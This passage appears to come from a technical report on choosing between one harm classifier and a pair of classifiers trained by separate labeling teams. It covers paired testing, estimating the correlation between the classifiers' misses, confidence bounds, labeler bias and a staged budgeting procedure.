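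Testing both options on the same cases takes far fewer cases than testing them on separate ones. Only cases that one option catches and the other misses help show which is better, as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains for paired tests of AI models. The fewer such cases, the less random variation they add. The table applies the paper's approximation to the running example. The correlation in the first column is between the single classifier's misses and the pair's, so it is not ρ.

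| Correlation between the two options' misses | Harmful cases on which they differ | Harmful test cases needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.2% | 2,440 |
| 0.5 | 8.2% | 1,230 |
| 0.8 | 3.4% | 510 |

Real comparisons show similar savings. Across 40 pairs of language models, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that the formula for separate samples required a median of 2.15 times as many cases as a paired test. A paired test can still have too few cases to detect a small improvement reliably. In an example from *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), 500 cases gave only a 25% chance of detecting one, and 2,000 gave nearly 80%.

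Annotators need not label every test case to find the better option. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, notes that cases on which all candidates agree cannot change their ranking by accuracy. In 108 comparisons, labeling only the disagreements was enough to choose the most accurate candidate every time. In the middle row of the table, only about 100 of the 1,230 harmful cases would need labels, plus any harmless cases on which the options differ. But labeling only disagreements does not show how much either option misses. Like back-to-back testing, it also overlooks shared misses, so it cannot measure ρ. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) found that 57% of a two-agent triage system's errors fell on cases where the agents agreed.

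All these comparisons require building both options. The single classifier needs N labels from the first team and the pair needs another N/2 from the second, so the developer would use 1.5 times the labeling budget before deciding how to allocate it. It is more practical to train two small pilot classifiers and estimate ρ from their misses.

If two classifiers each miss 18.1% and the estimated ρ is 0.3, the standard large-sample formula gives these 95% intervals:

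| Harmful cases judged by both classifiers | 95% interval for ρ |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07 to 0.53 |
| 500 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| 2,000 | 0.25 to 0.35 |

Distinguishing a correlation of 0.3 from the break-even value of 0.45 takes about 470 harmful cases, provided the break-even value is known. The 100-case row is consistent with the wide intervals that Alotaibi and Ahmed reported. *Harnessing Disagreement*, with 82,332 cases, had an interval of only 0.605 to 0.619.

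### When the average estimate is enough

Most developers don't need a statistically significant result, because the joint miss rate is linear in ρ. If each classifier's own miss rate p is fixed, then

expected joint miss rate = p² + (mean of ρ) · p(1−p)

A developer who is certain that ρ is 0.3 and one who thinks it equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5 should both expect the pair to miss 7.7%. To minimize expected misses, a developer should choose the pair whenever the mean estimate of ρ is below 0.45, however wide the interval. Uncertainty about p matters slightly because the joint miss rate is not linear in p. If p were equally likely to be 14% or 22% for both classifiers, the expected joint miss rate at ρ = 0.3 would be 7.8%.

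The decision is different for someone who must certify an upper limit on the miss rate. Suppose the system may miss at most 11% of harmful cases, and ρ is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.7. The pair then misses either 6.2% or 13.7%, so it has an even chance of exceeding the limit, while the single classifier stays within it. Or suppose 39 of 500 harmful test cases get past both classifiers. The estimated miss rate is 7.8%, but the 95% upper bound is just over 10%. The developer then has good reason to choose the pair but still cannot certify that it misses less than 10%.

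If none of n harmful test cases gets past both classifiers, the joint miss rate is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is because, if the true joint miss rate is q, the chance of seeing no joint miss in n cases is (1−q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives this "rule of three" for medical trials with more than 30 participants. With no joint misses, the upper bound is about 3% for 100 harmful cases and 0.3% for 1,000.

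Such results provide little information about rarer failures. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a clean result on 520 prompts is 77% as likely when the harm rate is 0.1% as when it is 0.05%. A developer could hardly use a clean result to show that a second classifier had halved the miss rate from 0.1% to 0.05%.

Testing the classifiers separately does not help either. According to *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), when components may depend on each other in any way, clean tests of each one give no better bound on their joint failures than clean tests of the whole system. Separate tests of two classifiers also need more labels, because one labeled case can test both.

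### What a measurement is worth

Measuring ρ is worthwhile only if the result could change the decision. The table gives expected misses in the running example for three beliefs about ρ.

| Equally likely values of ρ | Best choice without measuring | With perfect knowledge of ρ | Misses avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or 0.7 | 10.0% | 8.1% | about 19% |
| 0.1 or 0.5 | 7.7% | 7.4% | under 5% |
| 0.2 or 0.4 | 7.7% | 7.7% | none |

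In the first row, the mean ρ is 0.45, so the two options are tied. If the developer knew ρ exactly, they would choose the pair when ρ is 0.2 and miss 6.2%, and choose the single classifier when ρ is 0.7 and miss 10%, for an average of 8.1%. In the last row, the pair is better at both values of ρ, so measuring ρ would be wasted effort.

A rough measurement provides most of this benefit. With 100 harmful cases, the estimate would fall on the wrong side of 0.45 at most about 2% of the time if the true ρ were 0.2 or 0.7. Mistakes are more likely when ρ is close to 0.45, but they also increase the miss rate less. At ρ = 0.5, a developer who wrongly chose the pair would miss 10.7% of harmful cases instead of 10%.

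Measuring the correlation costs more than the test labels, because the developer must first set up a second team. If setup takes 20% of the budget and testing takes 10%, 70% remains for training. With a budget of 10,000 labels, the testing share would cover 100 harmful cases if one in ten test cases is harmful. The single classifier would then miss 11.1% of harmful cases, and the pair would miss 7.2% at ρ = 0.2. The average is 9.1%, so compared with training one classifier on the whole budget, measuring removes about 9% of expected misses instead of 19%.

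### Bounds from each category of harm

If the two classifiers were tested on different cases, nobody can count their joint misses. Littlewood and colleagues show that the classifiers' separate records, broken down by type of input, can still put bounds on the joint miss rate. Within each category of harm, the joint miss rate cannot exceed the better classifier's miss rate. Assuming that the classifiers miss independently within a category is usually optimistic, so it gives a plausible lower bound. The figures below are invented.

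| Category | Share of harmful cases | First classifier misses | Second classifier misses | Pair misses at most | Pair misses if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 40% | 5% | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Harassment | 40% | 30% | 5% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Weapons | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| All | 100% | 18% | 18% | 8% | 2% |

Given only the overall miss rates, the pair could miss up to 18%. The breakdown by category lowers that limit to 8%, so the pair would beat a single classifier that misses 10%. The 8% limit corresponds to a ρ of at most 0.32. If both classifiers were weak on harassment and strong on fraud, the limit would stay at 18%.

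Using data from the 1991 experiment by Eckhardt and colleagues, Littlewood and colleagues found that the upper limit on the joint failure rate was sometimes lower than the product of the two versions' overall failure rates. *Estimating bounds on the reliability of diverse systems* (2003) reports that such limits can come very close to the true joint failure rate. With few labels, though, the failure rate in each category is uncertain. Five misses in 100 cases give an estimate of 5% but a 95% upper bound of about 10%, so dividing a small test set into many categories can make the limit useless.

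### Using both classifiers' records

When both classifiers judge the same cases, each harmful case has four possible outcomes: both miss it, only the first misses it, only the second misses it, or neither does. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2002), in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Software-based Systems*, ask whether using all four counts gives a better estimate of how often both fail than using only the number of joint failures. They use Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior distribution describing what an assessor believes before testing and updates it with the results.

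The usual convenient prior for four outcomes is a Dirichlet distribution. With it, the extra counts don't affect the estimated share of joint misses, which depends only on how many cases were joint misses and how many were not. If the prior gives each outcome a weight of 1 and 5 of 100 cases are joint misses, the estimate is (1+5)/(4+100), or 5.8%, whether the classifiers made no other misses or 40 between them.

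The counts can help when the assessor already knows something about the separate miss rates. Littlewood and colleagues considered a case in which one version is known to fail on 1,000 inputs in a million and the other on 500. They assumed that, before the test, every joint failure rate from 0 to 500 per million is equally likely. In a test of 10,000 inputs, the first version fails 10 times and the second 5 times. The table gives 95% upper bounds on joint failures per million.

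| Joint failures in the test | Bound from joint failures alone | Bound from all four counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 286 | 180 |
| 1 | 396 | 271 |
| 3 | 465 | 413 |
| 5 | 480 | 485 |

The full record justifies more confidence in the pair than joint failures alone when the two versions' failures don't coincide. If every failure of the second version coincides with one of the first's, using only the joint failures gives a slightly optimistic bound.

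Because the model treats the separate failure rates as certain, the bound also rises, oddly, from 475 before testing to 485 afterward if neither version fails in the test. With those rates fixed, the fewer inputs that cause any failure, the more the failures must overlap. This is unlikely to matter for a developer whose classifiers each miss 18% of harmful cases, because almost any test will include some misses.

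In the running example, if the developer knew both miss rates exactly, a large-sample calculation makes each shared test case about as informative as 2.4 cases in which the developer counted only joint misses. That could help a developer with long separate records for the two classifiers, but not one whose only evidence about the separate miss rates comes from the same small test.

*Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (2026) estimates error correlations without true labels by assuming that different models' answers to any given prompt vary independently. The researchers called eight model-based classifiers 100 times each on 20 prompts. Only one prompt contradicted the assumption, which is what chance would produce. But a conventional trained classifier gives an input the same score every time, so repeated calls would not test the assumption.

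### Bounds from the most likely fault

A developer with no joint test data can still use the earlier guarantee from Popov and Strigini, which limits the pair's average miss rate to at most a single classifier's miss rate multiplied by p_max, the probability of the most likely blind spot. In the running example, the half-budget classifiers miss 18.1%, so the pair's average miss rate is guaranteed to be below 10% only if no blind spot has more than a 55% chance of being present.

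Certification needs a stricter condition, because it concerns bad outcomes as well as the average. If miss rates are roughly normally distributed, the pair's confidence bound is at most √(p_max(1+p_max)) times the bound for one classifier. This factor is 0.87 when p_max is 0.5, 0.33 when it is 0.1, and 0.10 when it is 0.01. Lowering a bound from 18.1% to 10% would require a p_max of about 0.25 or less.

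Bishop and Strigini (2014), in *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function*, derive a similar limit from the hardest input. If classifiers miss it with probability h, the pair misses at most h times as many cases as one classifier. Knowing the probability l for the easiest input as well gives a tighter limit:

joint miss rate ≤ (h + l)p − hl

In the earlier toy example, p was 18%, h was 70% and l was 5%. The first limit is 12.6%, and the second is 10.0%, which equals the pair's joint miss rate. Bishop and Strigini estimated h at 23% and l at 10% from about 3,000 programs written for one fairly simple problem. They know of no credible way to estimate either value for a specific new system, so for now these limits are mainly useful for checking whether a developer's assumptions are consistent.

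### When one team labels the test set

If the team that labeled the training data also labels the test set, the results won't show its systematic labeling mistakes. The table shows the results a test would give in the earlier example, where two teams each mislabeled a different 4% of harmful cases as harmless and the single classifier learned from the first team's labels.

| Which test cases count as harmful | Single classifier appears to miss | Pair appears to miss |
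|---|---|---|
| All that really are | 13.6% | 10.7% |
| Those the first team labels harmful | 10.0% | 10.3% |
| Those the second team labels harmful | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Those both teams label harmful | 10.0% | 10.0% |

With the first team's labels, the worse option appears slightly better. The bias also affects false positives. Suppose the test set has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless cases, and the first team labels 40 of the harmful ones harmless. The second classifier correctly flags about 33 of these, but they count as false positives. Its apparent false positive rate is then 3.2%, well above the 1% limit, and the developer might tighten its threshold even though it classified those 33 cases correctly.

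Keeping only the cases on which both teams agree hides both teams' blind spots and makes the two options look equal. For one test set, Yang had an independent annotator relabel 224 cases without seeing the original labels, then discarded the 31 disputed cases. This is a reasonable way to remove doubtful labels but would be a poor way to measure the value of a second labeling team. For that measurement, a third party should settle the disputed cases.

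Yang's rules also show how testing a safeguard on its developers' own cases can mislead. The rules had a miss rate of 53% on the outside set but only 6.1% on a set written by the project team, which had added rules when cases exposed gaps. The outside set also covered different kinds of action, so familiarity with the test does not explain the whole difference.

Statistical corrections exist for imperfect labels. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), for example, adjusts the threshold that a failure rate must meet when a language model judges the answers. But a correction based only on the labelers' overall error rate would not remove this bias, because the first team's errors match one classifier's misses much more closely than the other's. Even a third party who applies the harm policy faithfully will not find joint misses caused by a gap in the policy.

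### A staged procedure

A developer with enough money for 10,000 labels, after paying to set up both teams, could proceed as follows. The figures are illustrative.

1. **Build the test set.** Both teams label the same 500 suspected harmful cases, which uses 1,000 labels. A third party settles the disputes, and 300 cases turn out to be harmful. Neither classifier trains on them.
2. **Pilot both teams.** Each team labels 1,500 separate training examples under the same harm policy. The developer trains a classifier on each set and adjusts the thresholds on ordinary traffic, as Cunningham and colleagues did with WildChat. This needs few labels because most traffic is harmless.
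3. **Fit α.** The developer also trains a classifier on only 375 of one team's labels. If the miss rate at 1% false positives falls from 26.8% with 375 labels to 17.7% with 1,500, then α = ln(26.8/17.7) / ln 4, or 0.3. With 300 harmful test cases, this estimate is uncertain by about 0.2 in either direction, so ρ* could be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.55.
4. **Estimate ρ.** The developer counts the joint misses of the two pilot classifiers at the stricter thresholds that a pair needs. An estimate of 0.3 would be uncertain by about 0.12 in either direction.
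5. **Compare ρ with ρ\*.** The setup cost no longer counts, because the developer has already paid it, so the relevant break-even value is 0.45. If the estimate is close to the break-even value, more test labels are rarely worth buying, since a wrong choice would cost little.
6. **Commit the other 6,000 labels.** For a pair, each team labels 3,000 more examples, which gives each classifier 4,500. For a single classifier, the first team labels all 6,000, and the developer adds both teams' pilot labels for a total of 9,000.

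The pilot labels are useful whichever option the developer chooses, so the only extra expenses are the test labels and, if the developer chooses a single classifier, the second team's setup. With α = 0.3, training on 9,000 labels instead of 10,000 raises the single classifier's misses by about 3%.

The correlation may shift with more training, so the developer could buy the last 6,000 labels in two batches and estimate ρ again after the first. A developer who must also certify the finished system's miss rate should use fresh test cases, because the original ones influenced the choice between one classifier and two.
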